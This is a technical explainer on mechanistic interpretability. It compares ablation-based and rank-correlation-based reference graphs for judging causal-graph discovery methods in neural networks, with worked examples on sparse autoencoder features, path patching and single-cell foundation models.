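# Ablation and correlation as ground truth for causal graphs of neural networks

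## Causal graphs inside a neural network and what they are checked against

In a causal graph of a neural network, the nodes are variables inside the trained network, and an arrow from one node to another means that changing the first would change the second. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, draw these graphs to explain particular behaviours, such as how a language model picks the right name to end a sentence. Several automatic procedures now produce them. To judge a procedure, researchers compare its output with another graph, which papers usually call the "ground truth". Two common ways to get this second graph are ablation, which means overwriting one variable and seeing what else changes, and rank correlation, which picks out variables that rise and fall together as the input varies. The two methods can give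 quite different graphs for the same network.

### The network as a causal model

A trained network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from what earlier layers have computed. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small example as three equations:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. These equations make up a structural causal model, the standard formalism of causal inference. It consists of variables, an equation that gives each variable's value from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the variables set from outside the model. In a network of this kind, the input is the only such variable. It determines every activation, so if a neuron takes different values on two runs,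 the inputs must have differed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect* that networks that draw random numbers as they run, such as diffusion models, are an exception and need extra variables for the noise.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the causal model as the network paired with a distribution of inputs that represents the behaviour of interest. The same network therefore has different causal models for arithmetic prompts and factual questions.

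Neural networks are also deterministic, unlike the systems for which statisticians developed causal discovery. Many guarantees in that field require each variable to have independent noise. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, fit a sparse linear regression to recorded activations and state that they do not rely on those guarantees. The residual in their regression comes entirely from approximating a nonlinear function with a linear one. Experimenters also have freedoms with networks that biologists lack. McGrath and colleagues note that researchers know every parameter of the causal model, can read every variable at once and can run long chains of interventions quickly. But the parameters have no obvious meaning, and researchers have not settled what should count as one variable.

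That last question is the choice of unit, the internal variable that serves as a node. A unit may be a single neuron, which is one coordinate of a layer's activations. It may be an attention head, a component of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that moves information from one position in the text to another. Because a neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, many researchers prefer the features of a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, an auxiliary network that splits a layer's activations into a large number of directions of which few are active at once. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give its equations:

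h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The vector x holds the layer's activations, the longer vector h holds the feature activations, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, which rewards an accurate reconstruction x̂ and penalises the total activity of the features. In practice the reconstruction is not exact, so a graph over SAE features leaves out whatever the features miss.

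### Why the wiring does not settle the question

A network's code specifies which activations enter which computation, so in a sense researchers already have its causal graph. But that graph is nearly useless to them, because almost everything in it influences almost everything later. Bleher (2026) observes in *The Tangled Web They Weave* that intervening on single neurons links each one to all the neurons downstream of it, which merely reproduces the architecture.

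Transformers are denser still, because each component adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and all later components read from that sum. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore also draw edges between components in non-adjacent layers, which gives GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, about 32,000 edges. Their algorithm kept 68 of these edges for a task where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

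Researchers therefore want a graph of the influence that matters on a stated set of inputs, and they have to decide how much influence matters. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene-activity data from single cells. It set each of 4,065 SAE features in one layer to zero in turn and recorded how the features in three later layers responded. An effect counted as an edge if its standardised size was above 0.5 and it was sufficiently consistent across 20 cells. That rule yielded 1,393,850 edges, with a median of 284 per feature and none for eight features. A stricter rule would have yielded fewer edges from the same wiring.

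The choice of inputs can affect the graph just as much. Bleher hand-built a small network that sorts points in the plane into four quadrants, then computed a separate graph from the inputs in each quadrant. Each graph had ten edges, and no two graphs shared an edge.

The density of a causal graph also depends on the choice of unit. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that a fully connected network can turn out to carry out a computation with far fewer connections when its neurons are grouped into larger variables. A network has one causal graph for each choice of units, inputs and cutoff, so comparing two graphs makes sense only if those choices match.

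### Observation and intervention

Geiger and colleagues use a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose that one location inside it, L, holds the sum x + y, and that z is added only afterwards. If the dataset tends to pair large values of x with large values of z, the activation at L will correlate with z, and one could predict z from it fairly well, although L contributes nothing about z to the answer. To test what L contributes, one can run the network on (1, 2, 3) but overwrite L with the value it has when the input is (4, 5, 6). If L holds x + y and nothing else that the network uses, the output will be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of the original 6.

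The correlation between L and z is observational because it comes from activations recorded while the network runs undisturbed. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, define a quantity as observational if the joint distribution of recorded activations and target outputs determines it. This includes correlations, rank tests, differences between class means, and the coefficients of linear probes, which are simple models fitted to predict something from activations.

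Overwriting L is an intervention, and quantities computed from such runs are interventional. The do-operator is the notation for interventions in causal inference. The operation do(Z = z′) replaces the equation for Z with the constant z′, leaves every other equation unchanged, and recomputes everything downstream.

Guo and colleagues prove that observation, however extensive, cannot in general replace intervention. Their proof considers the function F that maps a layer's activations to the output. Natural prompts produce activations that vary in some directions and stay constant in others. Suppose we add to F a linear term that is zero on every activation that occurs but slopes along one of the constant directions. All recorded values stay the same, and so do their correlations. But the effect of an intervention along that direction changes, and the slope can be chosen to give that effect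 any size and either sign.

The proof requires the intervention's average push to point at least partly outside the directions in which the recorded activations vary. With few prompts, this condition is easy to meet. Guo and colleagues evaluated their interventions on groups of at most eleven prompts, and nearly all of the typical push fell outside the variation within a group. A researcher with access to the weights can resolve the ambiguity by computing the slope of F directly, but the evidence is then no longer purely observational.

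Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out what each kind of evidence supports, using refusal as an example. If the activations in a layer predict whether a language model will refuse a request, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, they may conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Calling the layer the refusal mechanism would go beyond both findings.

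### Total and direct effect

An intervention on one variable can reach another by several routes, and it makes a difference which routes one counts. McGrath and colleagues define the total effect of changing Z to z′ on a later variable Y, for a given input x, as

TE = Y(x | do(Z = z′)) − Y(x)

This is the change in Y when the new value of Z spreads freely through the network. For the direct effect, the experimenter also holds all the other variables M at the values m(x) they had on the undisturbed run:

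DE = Y(x | do(Z = z′, M = m(x))) − Y(x)

Only the route that runs straight from Z to Y can then carry the change.

An example with three units shows how much total and direct effects can differ. Suppose that B = 2A and C = 3B − 5A, so that when A = 1, B = 2 and C = 1. If A is set to zero and B is allowed to respond, both B and C fall to zero, and the total effect on C is −1. If A is set to zero but B is held at 2, C rises to 6, a direct effect of +5. The indirect effect, through B alone, is −6. In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) shows that this also holds approximately for the most influential attention heads of GPT-2 Small, which is not linear.

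Plain ablation measures the total effect of one node on another. In a chain where A influences B and B influences C, with no direct link from A to C, ablating A also changes C. A graph of total effects therefore has an arrow from A to C, while a graph of direct effects does not. Whether an effect is direct depends on which nodes the graph includes, as well as on the network. If B is left out, A's influence on C becomes direct.

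### Discovery methods and reference graphs

A discovery method outputs a graph over units or a ranking of candidate edges. Researchers score the method against a reference graph, which they treat as correct. They obtain the reference in one of three ways. They ablate units and record which others respond, correlate the activations of pairs of units, or use a network with a planted mechanism. A planted mechanism is a computation that someone built or trained the network to carry out, so the graph is known beforehand.

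The kind of data a method uses and the source of its reference are separate choices. The regression method of Yin and colleagues uses only observational data, but they score it on 16 synthetic cases with planted circuits and one natural task. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, also begin with an observational score. They look for triples of SAE features in which two earlier features jointly predict a later one, and then ablate one of the earlier pair to see whether the later feature responds. The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues uses interventions from the start. They compare its output with two planted circuits and with three that earlier researchers had traced by hand, largely by overwriting activations. The hand-traced circuits are therefore ablation references made with a good deal of human judgement.

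### Scoring one graph against another

Precision is the share of a method's edges that the reference also contains. Recall is the share of the reference's edges that the method found. In the main experiment of Droste and colleagues, on the language model Pythia-160M, ablation had a strong effect in 38,125 of 262,735 candidate triples, with the threshold for a strong effect set at two standard deviations of the later feature's activation. With the ablation results as the reference, the candidate list has a precision of 14.5 per cent. Its recall is unknown because nobody ablated the combinations that earlier filtering had removed. Papers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is zero if either is zero.

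Most methods give each candidate edge a score, so precision and recall depend on the cutoff for including an edge. Instead of picking one cutoff, a researcher can lower it step by step, plot precision against recall, and report the area under the curve (AUPRC). A common alternative is the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate, the share of absent edges that the method wrongly includes. *CausalDynamics* (2025) prefers AUPRC for sparse graphs because AUPRC depends on how rare true edges are. For example, if 68 of 32,000 candidate edges are real, a method that recovers all of them at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent looks excellent on an ROC curve. Its precision is only 4 per cent, because it also returns about 1,600 false edges.

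The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of edges one has to add, delete or reverse to turn one graph into the other, so lower is better. Papers differ on how to count a reversed edge. *Composable Causality* (2026) counts it as one error, while *Scalable Temporal Anomaly Causality Discovery in Large Systems* (2024) counts it as two, a wrong edge and a missing one. This seldom matters inside a feedforward network, because later layers cannot influence earlier ones. A method that respects the order of the layers never reverses an edge, so its SHD is the number of missing edges plus the number of extra ones.

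A more serious problem is that SHD favors algorithms that report few edges. *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (2026) includes a test with two true edges. The algorithms PC and GES found both but also reported so many false edges that their SHDs were 14 and 15. NOTEARS and DAGMA found only one of the two but scored much better, with an SHD of 2. An algorithm that returned no edges would have had the same score.

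### Two uses of rank correlation

Papers in this literature use Spearman's coefficient, the correlation between the ranks of two variables' values, for two different purposes, and they tend to mix the two.

A researcher can use correlation to draw the edges of a causal graph by recording two units on many inputs, computing the coefficient between their activations, and connecting them if it is high enough. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026) does something similar in a model of fluid flow, but it correlates each SAE feature with enstrophy, a physical measure of how strongly the fluid swirls. The best feature reached 0.85. About a tenth of all features exceeded 0.30, the cutoff that only one in a hundred coefficients should pass by chance, so a cutoff that guards against chance can still let through many associations.

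Researchers can also use the coefficient to grade a discovery method. Each data point is then a candidate edge, with the method's score for it and its effect as measured by ablation. A high coefficient means that the method ranks the edges in much the same order as ablation does. McGrath and colleagues made a similar comparison for layers instead of edges, looking at correlation in general rather than Spearman's coefficient in particular. They compared an easily computed estimate of each layer's direct effect on the output with the measured effect of ablating that layer, and found little correlation except in the late layers.

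A reference is correlational only if it consists of correlations between two units' activations. A paper that compares edge scores with ablation effects uses an interventional reference, even if it reports the agreement as a rank correlation. A claim such as "Spearman 0.8 with the ground truth" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows whether the coefficient was computed over inputs or over edges.

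## Building a reference graph by ablation

To build a reference graph by ablation, a researcher overwrites a unit's value and draws an arrow from that unit to each later unit that changes by more than a cutoff. The graph depends on the replacement value as well as the choice of units, inputs and cutoff.

### From one ablation to a graph

The researcher first picks the source units and a set of prompts, runs the network undisturbed on each prompt, and stores the activation of every unit. This is the clean run. Then they run the network on the same prompt again, overwrite unit i with a replacement value ã, and let the later layers recompute from there. The difference between the two runs is the total effect on a later unit j, as defined earlier:

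Δᵢⱼ(x) = aⱼ(x | do(aᵢ = ã)) − aⱼ(x)

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j and x is the prompt. In a language model, each unit has a separate activation at every token position. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) treats a feature at each position as its own node if the prompts share a template. Otherwise, it sums the effects over positions before averaging over prompts.

Raw differences are hard to compare, because a change of 0.2 is large for a unit that ranges from 0 to 0.5 and negligible for one that reaches 50. The usual remedy is to divide the mean difference by a standard deviation:

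dᵢⱼ = mean of Δᵢⱼ(x) over prompts / sⱼ

Papers define sⱼ differently. Droste and colleagues use the spread of the later feature's own activation, so d measures the size of the response relative to the feature's normal variation. The alternative is to use the spread of the difference Δ across prompts, so d measures how consistent the response is. Suppose an ablation lowers a unit's activation by 0.010 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across prompts. Dividing by the spread of Δ gives a d of −2, a very strong effect. If the unit normally ranges from 0 to 50, the same change is trivial when divided by the spread of its activation.

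The last step is to keep the pairs whose d exceeds a cutoff in absolute value. Often the sign must also agree across most prompts. Both rules discard some real influences. If unit i raises unit j on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half, the mean is zero and the graph has no edge from i to j, even though i affects j on every prompt.

### Replacement values

McGrath and colleagues give formulas for the common replacement values, of which three matter most here:

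- Zero ablation: ã = 0.
- Mean ablation: ã is the average of aᵢ over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation: ã = aᵢ(x′), the unit's value on another prompt x′ drawn at random.

Setting a unit to zero is the easiest ablation to implement, but the unit may never take that value in normal operation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traces how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and raises the concern that later units may rely on a component's average activation as a constant offset. Zeroing the component removes this offset along with the information. The study therefore replaces each attention head's output with its mean over sentences that have the same template but three unrelated names. The mean no longer indicates which name is correct, but it preserves the grammar of the sentence and the fact that the head is outputting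 a name.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the chosen prompts. A unit with the same nonzero value on every prompt therefore has no outgoing edges under either method, while zero ablation may give it many.

Mean and resample ablation can also disagree. Suppose a unit Z is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, and a later unit computes Z². Mean ablation sets Z to 0, so the later unit falls from 1 to 0 and the graph gains an edge. Resampling sets Z to +1 or −1, so the later unit stays at 1 and the graph gains no edge. Resampling uses only values the network really produces, but its results are noisy because they depend on which prompt supplied the value. McGrath and colleagues averaged the effects over 15 alternative prompts for this reason.

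*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes mean activations separately for each token position and notes that this can leak information. If one prompt is longer than all the others, the mean at its last position is that prompt's own activation, so ablating there removes nothing. The paper also describes optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

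The replacement value that does the least damage varies between networks. In image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that ablating to zero did significantly less damage than ablating to the mean. The choice of replacement can also change how a method is judged. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 Small by ablating them one at a time, the ranking scored 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with the mean.

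Zero is easier to justify as the ablation value for SAE features. According to *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), an SAE's training penalty and constant terms lead a feature to be active only when it moves the layer's activation away from the mean, so zero is the feature's default value.

### Ablating a feature of a sparse autoencoder

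The original network never computes SAE features, so there is no slot in it for the experimenter to overwrite. They have to turn a change in a feature into a change in the layer's activation vector x. Marks and colleagues write x as an exact sum:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a constant vector, and ε is the reconstruction error. To ablate feature i, the experimenter replaces x with x − fᵢvᵢ. Everything else, including ε, passes to the later layers unchanged. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removes sets of features by subtracting the sum of their contributions.

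If we set fᵢ to zero, decode the remaining features and feed the result to the next layer, we also drop ε, and the later units respond to both changes at once. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a small language model, ε accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance, and removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. That disruption could easily hide the effect of one feature.

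The experimenter also uses an SAE to measure the response, passing the later layer's activations from both runs through that layer's SAE and comparing the features. This is more complicated with a TopK SAE, which keeps the k features with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed single features in small Pythia models and found that the selection in the next layer changed in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Features that entered or left the selection accounted for roughly three quarters or more of the squared change. Because selection depends on the other features' scores, a feature can drop to zero even when its own score has not changed. An edge to that feature then partly reflects the SAE's selection rule as well as the network.

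Retraining the SAE may also give different nodes. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several SAEs on the same layer of an image model from different random starts and paired their features by direction. In 12 to 70 per cent of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the SAE's size, ablating either feature changed the model's output in nearly the same way. An ablation graph over SAE features is therefore specific to the SAEs that supplied its nodes.

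### Isolating direct effects with path patching

To draw a graph of direct effects instead of the total effects that plain ablation measures, researchers use path patching, a technique that *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes it as four runs of the network:

1. Run the original prompt and store all activations.
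2. Run an alternative prompt and store all activations.
3. Run the original prompt with the sending head set to its value from the alternative prompt and all other heads frozen at their original values. Record what the receiving head now computes.
4. Run the original prompt again with only the receiving head changed, to the value recorded in step 3, and see how the output changes.

The third run gives the direct effect of one unit on another, and the fourth measures how much that connection affects the final answer. Papers use either quantity as an edge weight. *Interpretability in the Wild* uses the effect on the answer and works backwards from the output. Patching the direct routes to the output identified three heads in layers 9 and 10 that copy the correct name. Patching the routes into those heads' queries, the vectors that determine which positions a head attends to, then identified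 four heads in layers 7 and 8.

Whether an influence counts as direct again depends on the chosen nodes. *Interpretability in the Wild* freezes the other attention heads but recomputes the MLPs, the blocks of neurons between attention layers, so an influence that passes through an MLP counts as direct.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of routes. Their example is a network with two layer functions, f₀ and f₁, and connections that skip each layer:

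G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route to the output. If each appearance has its own copy of the input, the experimenter can change one route without changing the others. Suppose f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(a) = 3a, which gives G(1) = 12. Changing the input from 1 to 0 only on the route through f₀ and then f₁ lowers the output to 6. Setting f₀ to its value at input 0 everywhere it is used lowers the output to 4. So the total effect of f₀ is −8, of which −6 passes through f₁ and −2 goes directly to the output.

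Marks and colleagues estimate direct effects from slopes instead of extra runs. They take the slope of a later feature with respect to an earlier one and subtract the product of slopes along each route through an intermediate node. In the earlier example with B = 2A and C = 3B − 5A, they would subtract 3 × 2 = 6 from the total slope of 1, which leaves −5 as the direct effect of A on C.

### Two ablation graphs of single-cell models

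Kendiukhov applied the procedure at scale in two studies. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined the single-cell models Geneformer and scGPT, starting from features with well-documented biological associations. The later study is the exhaustive map of Geneformer described above. Both studies gave Geneformer inputs that included cells from K562, a human leukaemia cell line.

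| | Selected features | All active layer-5 features |
|---|---|---|
| Source features | 120 (30 each in layers 0, 5, 11 and 15) | 4,065 |
| Cells | 200 | 20 |
| Later layers measured | All | 6, 11 and 17 |
| Reported edges | 52,116 | 1,393,850 |
| Computing time | 7.5 hours | 17.7 hours |

For each cell, Kendiukhov encodes the source layer with its SAE, sets one feature to zero, and decodes both versions. Kendiukhov then adds only the difference between the two decoded vectors to the network's activations, which leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. The later layers run, and their SAEs encode the clean and ablated activations. The cutoff of 0.5 mentioned earlier applies to Cohen's d, the standardised mean difference, and the change must also have the same sign in more than 70 per cent of cells. Kendiukhov calls the denominator of d a pooled standard deviation, but the procedure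 tracks only the mean and variance of the change. As a result, d reflects how consistent the change is across cells more than how large it is.

The rule is also less strict with fewer cells. A d of 0.5 corresponds to a t-statistic of 7.1 with 200 cells but only 2.2 with 20, just beyond the conventional 5 per cent threshold. The exhaustive study applied the rule to up to 13,824 targets per source feature, so some of the weaker edges are probably due to chance in which cells were sampled.

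Kendiukhov presents the exhaustive graph as a 27-fold expansion over 52,116 edges from 30 features. But the earlier paper attributes those edges to 120 features, and its counts for the four source layers add up to 164,872, not 52,116. Its scGPT total is 31,380 edges, while the layer counts add up to 102,547. The average number of edges per source feature to a given layer is a better basis for comparison. The 30 selected features in layer 5 averaged 191 edges to layer 6 and 62 to layer 17. For the full set of 4,065 features, the averages were 171 and 63. The two studies agree well on this measure, and the larger graph is larger mainly because it includes more source features.

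In the main Geneformer run with selected features, 80 per cent of the edges were negative, meaning that the target fell when the source was removed. The source was therefore raising the target in the undisturbed network, which most readers would call excitation, but Kendiukhov calls these edges inhibitory.

The earlier study also compares its ablation graph with a co-activation graph based on pointwise mutual information, which is high when two features are active together more often than they would be if they were independent. Between 91 and 95 per cent of the features that responded to ablation were also targets in the co-activation graph. A random set of features would have overlapped almost as much, because the co-activation graph's targets included 4,101 to 4,369 of the 4,608 features in each layer, or 89 to 95 per cent. The two graphs also had no source features in common, so they shared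 no candidate edge on which they could agree or disagree. These results therefore do not support Kendiukhov's conclusion that each method validates the other.

A separate test compared predictions from the ablation graphs with laboratory experiments that turn down individual genes in K562 cells. The predicted direction of the effect was right for 56.4 per cent of gene pairs, where guessing would give 50, and the rank correlation between predicted and measured effect sizes was 0.038. An ablation graph can therefore describe Geneformer correctly but be a poor guide to which genes control which in a cell.

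### What it costs

One ablated run shows how every later unit responds, so the number of runs is the number of source units times the number of inputs, however many targets there are. In the exhaustive study, ablating 4,065 features in each of 20 cells took 81,300 runs and covered about 56 million candidate pairs.

The clean run doesn't depend on which unit is ablated, so the experimenter needs to compute it only once per input. Kendiukhov stored the clean results, which cut the computing time from roughly 20 days to 17.7 hours on a laptop. At the same rate, mapping every source layer of Geneformer would take nearly two weeks, still using only 20 cells and three target layers.

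Measuring direct effects on the receiving units need not take more compute. In the third run of path patching, the experimenter can record each receiver's response and then reset it to its clean value before the computation continues, so one run per sender covers all receivers. The fourth run takes the most compute because it must be repeated for every pair of units on each prompt. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

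Attribution patching takes less compute than ablation. It uses gradients to estimate every unit's effect on a single output number, with two forward passes and one backward pass. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most SAE features, but it underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they averaged gradients over ten intermediate points. These estimates help narrow down candidates, but a reference graph built from them needs to be checked against real ablations.

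### Why a response is evidence of influence

The argument for using ablation as a reference compares two runs that differ in one respect. For a source unit A, a later unit B and an upstream unit C that normally drives both, it goes as follows:

1. In the ablated run, the experimenter sets the value of A, so C no longer determines it.
2. Both runs use the same input and the same weights, and the network is deterministic.
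3. Any unit that does not depend on A therefore has the same value in both runs. This includes C.
4. B has a different value in the two runs.
5. The change in A must therefore have produced the change in B, by some route through the network.

Suppose that A = 2C and B = 3C, with no connection from A to B. A and B are perfectly correlated across prompts, but if the experimenter sets A to zero on a prompt where C = 1, B is still 3, so the ablation graph correctly has no edge from A to B. In a medical trial, researchers randomise treatment because they cannot observe the same patient both with and without it. An experimenter can run a network on the same prompt with and without the ablation, so each prompt serves as its own control.

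The first premise is the most demanding, because the experimenter has to change A and nothing else at that point in the network. This is straightforward for a neuron. But subtracting an SAE feature's direction changes the whole activation vector, and re-encoding that vector could give other features in the same layer different values. The experimenter can interpret the result as the effect of one feature only by accepting the SAE's way of dividing up the layer.

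The conclusion is also limited to the inputs and replacement value used. If ablating A does not change B, A may still influence B in the undisturbed network, because other units can compensate for the loss of A. A clear change in B is therefore stronger evidence for an edge than the lack of a change is against one.

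## Building a reference graph from rank correlation, and where it departs from ablation

Ablation needs a separate run for each source unit on every input, while rank correlation needs only one run of the unmodified network per input. The two methods can produce graphs that share almost no edges.

### Spearman's coefficient

Spearman's coefficient measures how consistently one variable rises with another. According to MathWorld's *Spearman Rank Correlation Coefficient*, Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904. To compute it for two units, the researcher takes their activations on n inputs and replaces each activation with its rank among that unit's own values, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest. The coefficient is the ordinary Pearson correlation of the ranks:

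ρ = Σ(Rₖ − R̄)(Sₖ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rₖ − R̄)² · Σ(Sₖ − S̄)²)

Here Rₖ and Sₖ are the two units' ranks on input k, and R̄ and S̄ are the mean ranks. If neither unit has the same activation on two inputs, this reduces to a shorter formula, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman coefficient of rank correlation* also gives:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdₖ² / (n(n² − 1)), where dₖ = Rₖ − Sₖ

Suppose that on five inputs an earlier unit has the activations 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 2.0 and 7.5, and a later unit has 1, 3, 2, 10 and 50. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

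ρ depends only on the order of the values. If a later unit computes the exponential or the cube of an earlier one, ρ is exactly 1, while the Pearson correlation of the raw values would be lower. This suits neural networks, which contain many nonlinear functions that never reverse the order of their inputs. But ρ can miss a relationship that changes direction. If Z is a standard normal variable and a later unit computes Z², ρ is 0, although Z determines the later unit. Setting Z to zero would change that unit by 0.71 of its standard deviation on average.

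### From recordings to edges

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network undisturbed on a set of inputs and record every unit's activation.
2. Rank each unit's activations across the inputs.
3. Compute ρ for every pair of an earlier and a later unit.
4. Draw an arrow from the earlier unit to the later one if the absolute value of ρ exceeds a cutoff.

Correlation is symmetric, so the direction of each arrow has to come from the architecture. Yin and colleagues also take direction from the architecture in their regression method, with arrows running from earlier layers to later ones and, within a layer, from attention activations to MLP activations. This rules out backward arrows, but it gives no evidence that a forward arrow belongs in the graph.

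In a language model, an observation is usually one token, and the researcher compares the two units' activations at the same position. But attention heads move information between positions. An earlier unit might fire on a name near the start of a sentence and influence a later unit only at the end, and a same-position correlation would miss this. Similarly, Guo and colleagues prove that a linear probe that reads only the final position predicts no effect from zeroing a feature that never fires there, whatever the feature's true first-order effect. With ablation, the researcher can compare the clean and ablated runs at every position.

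### When most activations are zero

SAE features are zero on most tokens, so most of a feature's values are tied. Tied values are usually each given the average of the ranks they occupy. If a feature is zero on eight out of ten tokens, those eight values occupy ranks 1 to 8, so each gets rank 4.5.

The shorter formula for ρ is then wrong, sometimes badly. Suppose feature A fires only on the first two of ten tokens and feature B only on the next two. The Pearson correlation of their ranks is −0.25, but the shorter formula gives +0.39. The error grows as features become rarer. For two features that each fire on 1 per cent of a large set of tokens, but never on the same token, the correct coefficient is −0.01 and the shorter formula gives 0.97. A researcher who used it would connect almost every pair of rare features.

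Even with the correct formula, ρ between two rare features mainly measures whether they fire on the same tokens. If both fire on exactly the same 1 per cent of tokens, their coefficient is above 0.999 even if the strengths of their activations are unrelated, because nearly all of the agreement comes from the shared zeros. *A Note about* (2018) describes this effect in maps that score how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's output. Two random vectors of 784 positive numbers have a coefficient above 0.8 once the same half of their entries is set to zero.

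*A Note about* recommends leaving out the pixels that did not change between the baseline and the input, which account for the shared zeros. The equivalent for SAE features would be to keep only tokens on which at least one of the two fires, but this can make unrelated features look negatively correlated. If two unrelated features each fire on 1 per cent of tokens, only one of them fires on almost all of the tokens kept, so ρ is about −0.85. Keeping only tokens where both fire avoids this, but it leaves few tokens and discards the information about how often the features fire together.

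Sparsity also limits the values that ρ can take. *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies variables that are continuous apart from a large share of exact zeros, using a version of ρ that does not rescale for ties. If the two variables' shares of zeros are p₁ and p₂, the maximum of this version is 1 − max(p₁³, p₂³). When p₁ + p₂ is above 1, its minimum is −3(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For two features that are each zero on 99 per cent of tokens, the maximum is 0.03, even if they are identical.

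Dividing by √((1 − p₁³)(1 − p₂³)) turns this version into the usual coefficient with averaged ranks, which does reach 1 for identical features. But if one feature is rarer than the other, the usual coefficient is limited too. With p₂ as the larger share of zeros, its maximum is

ρ_max = √((1 − p₂³) / (1 − p₁³))

If one feature fires on 10 per cent of tokens and the other on 1 per cent, their rank correlation ρ cannot exceed 0.33. A cutoff of 0.5 would exclude the pair even if the rare feature fired only when the common one did.

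Rank correlation is even worse at detecting negative relationships. Suppose two features each fire on 1 per cent of tokens and one always suppresses the other. The lowest possible ρ is −0.01, so no practical cutoff would catch the suppression. Ablating the suppressing feature on the tokens where it fires could reveal it, because the other feature would switch on. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses insurance data with the same asymmetry. More than 90 per cent of the 40,284 policyholders made no motor insurance claims, and more than 90 per cent made no home insurance claims. The coefficient between the two claim counts could only lie between −0.016 and 0.17, and the estimate was 0.003. In a simulation from the same paper, a coefficient of 0.35 indicated a strong association because the maximum was 0.40.

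One cutoff for all pairs therefore favours pairs of features that fire about equally often. Dividing each coefficient by its maximum would correct for this, but it would also magnify the noise in coefficients based on a few tokens. On a small set of prompts, many features never fire, so their ρ is undefined. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Look Before You Steer*, where they computed Pearson correlations between SAE features on 99 prompts. They advise caution about the summary statistics because so many features never fired.

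### Matching features across layers

Researchers used correlation to match units between networks before they used it to draw graphs of a single network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* describes earlier work by Li and colleagues, who paired the units of two networks by correlation. Some units had a single counterpart, while others matched only as groups. Units in one network can't influence units in the other, so these correlations came from the shared inputs and from what both networks had learned to detect.

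Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, applied the idea to adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and compared each of the 24,576 SAE features in one layer with every feature in the next, about 6.6 billion pairs in all. They used four measures, and Spearman's coefficient was not among them:

- Pearson correlation of the activations.
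- Jaccard similarity: of the tokens on which at least one feature fires, the share on which both do.
- Sufficiency: how often the later feature fires when the earlier one does.
- Necessity: how often the earlier feature fires when the later one does.

For the last three, a feature counted as firing if its activation was at least 20 per cent of its maximum. Sufficiency and necessity avoid the problem with unequal firing rates. If a rare later feature fires only when a common earlier one does, necessity is 1 however much their rates differ.

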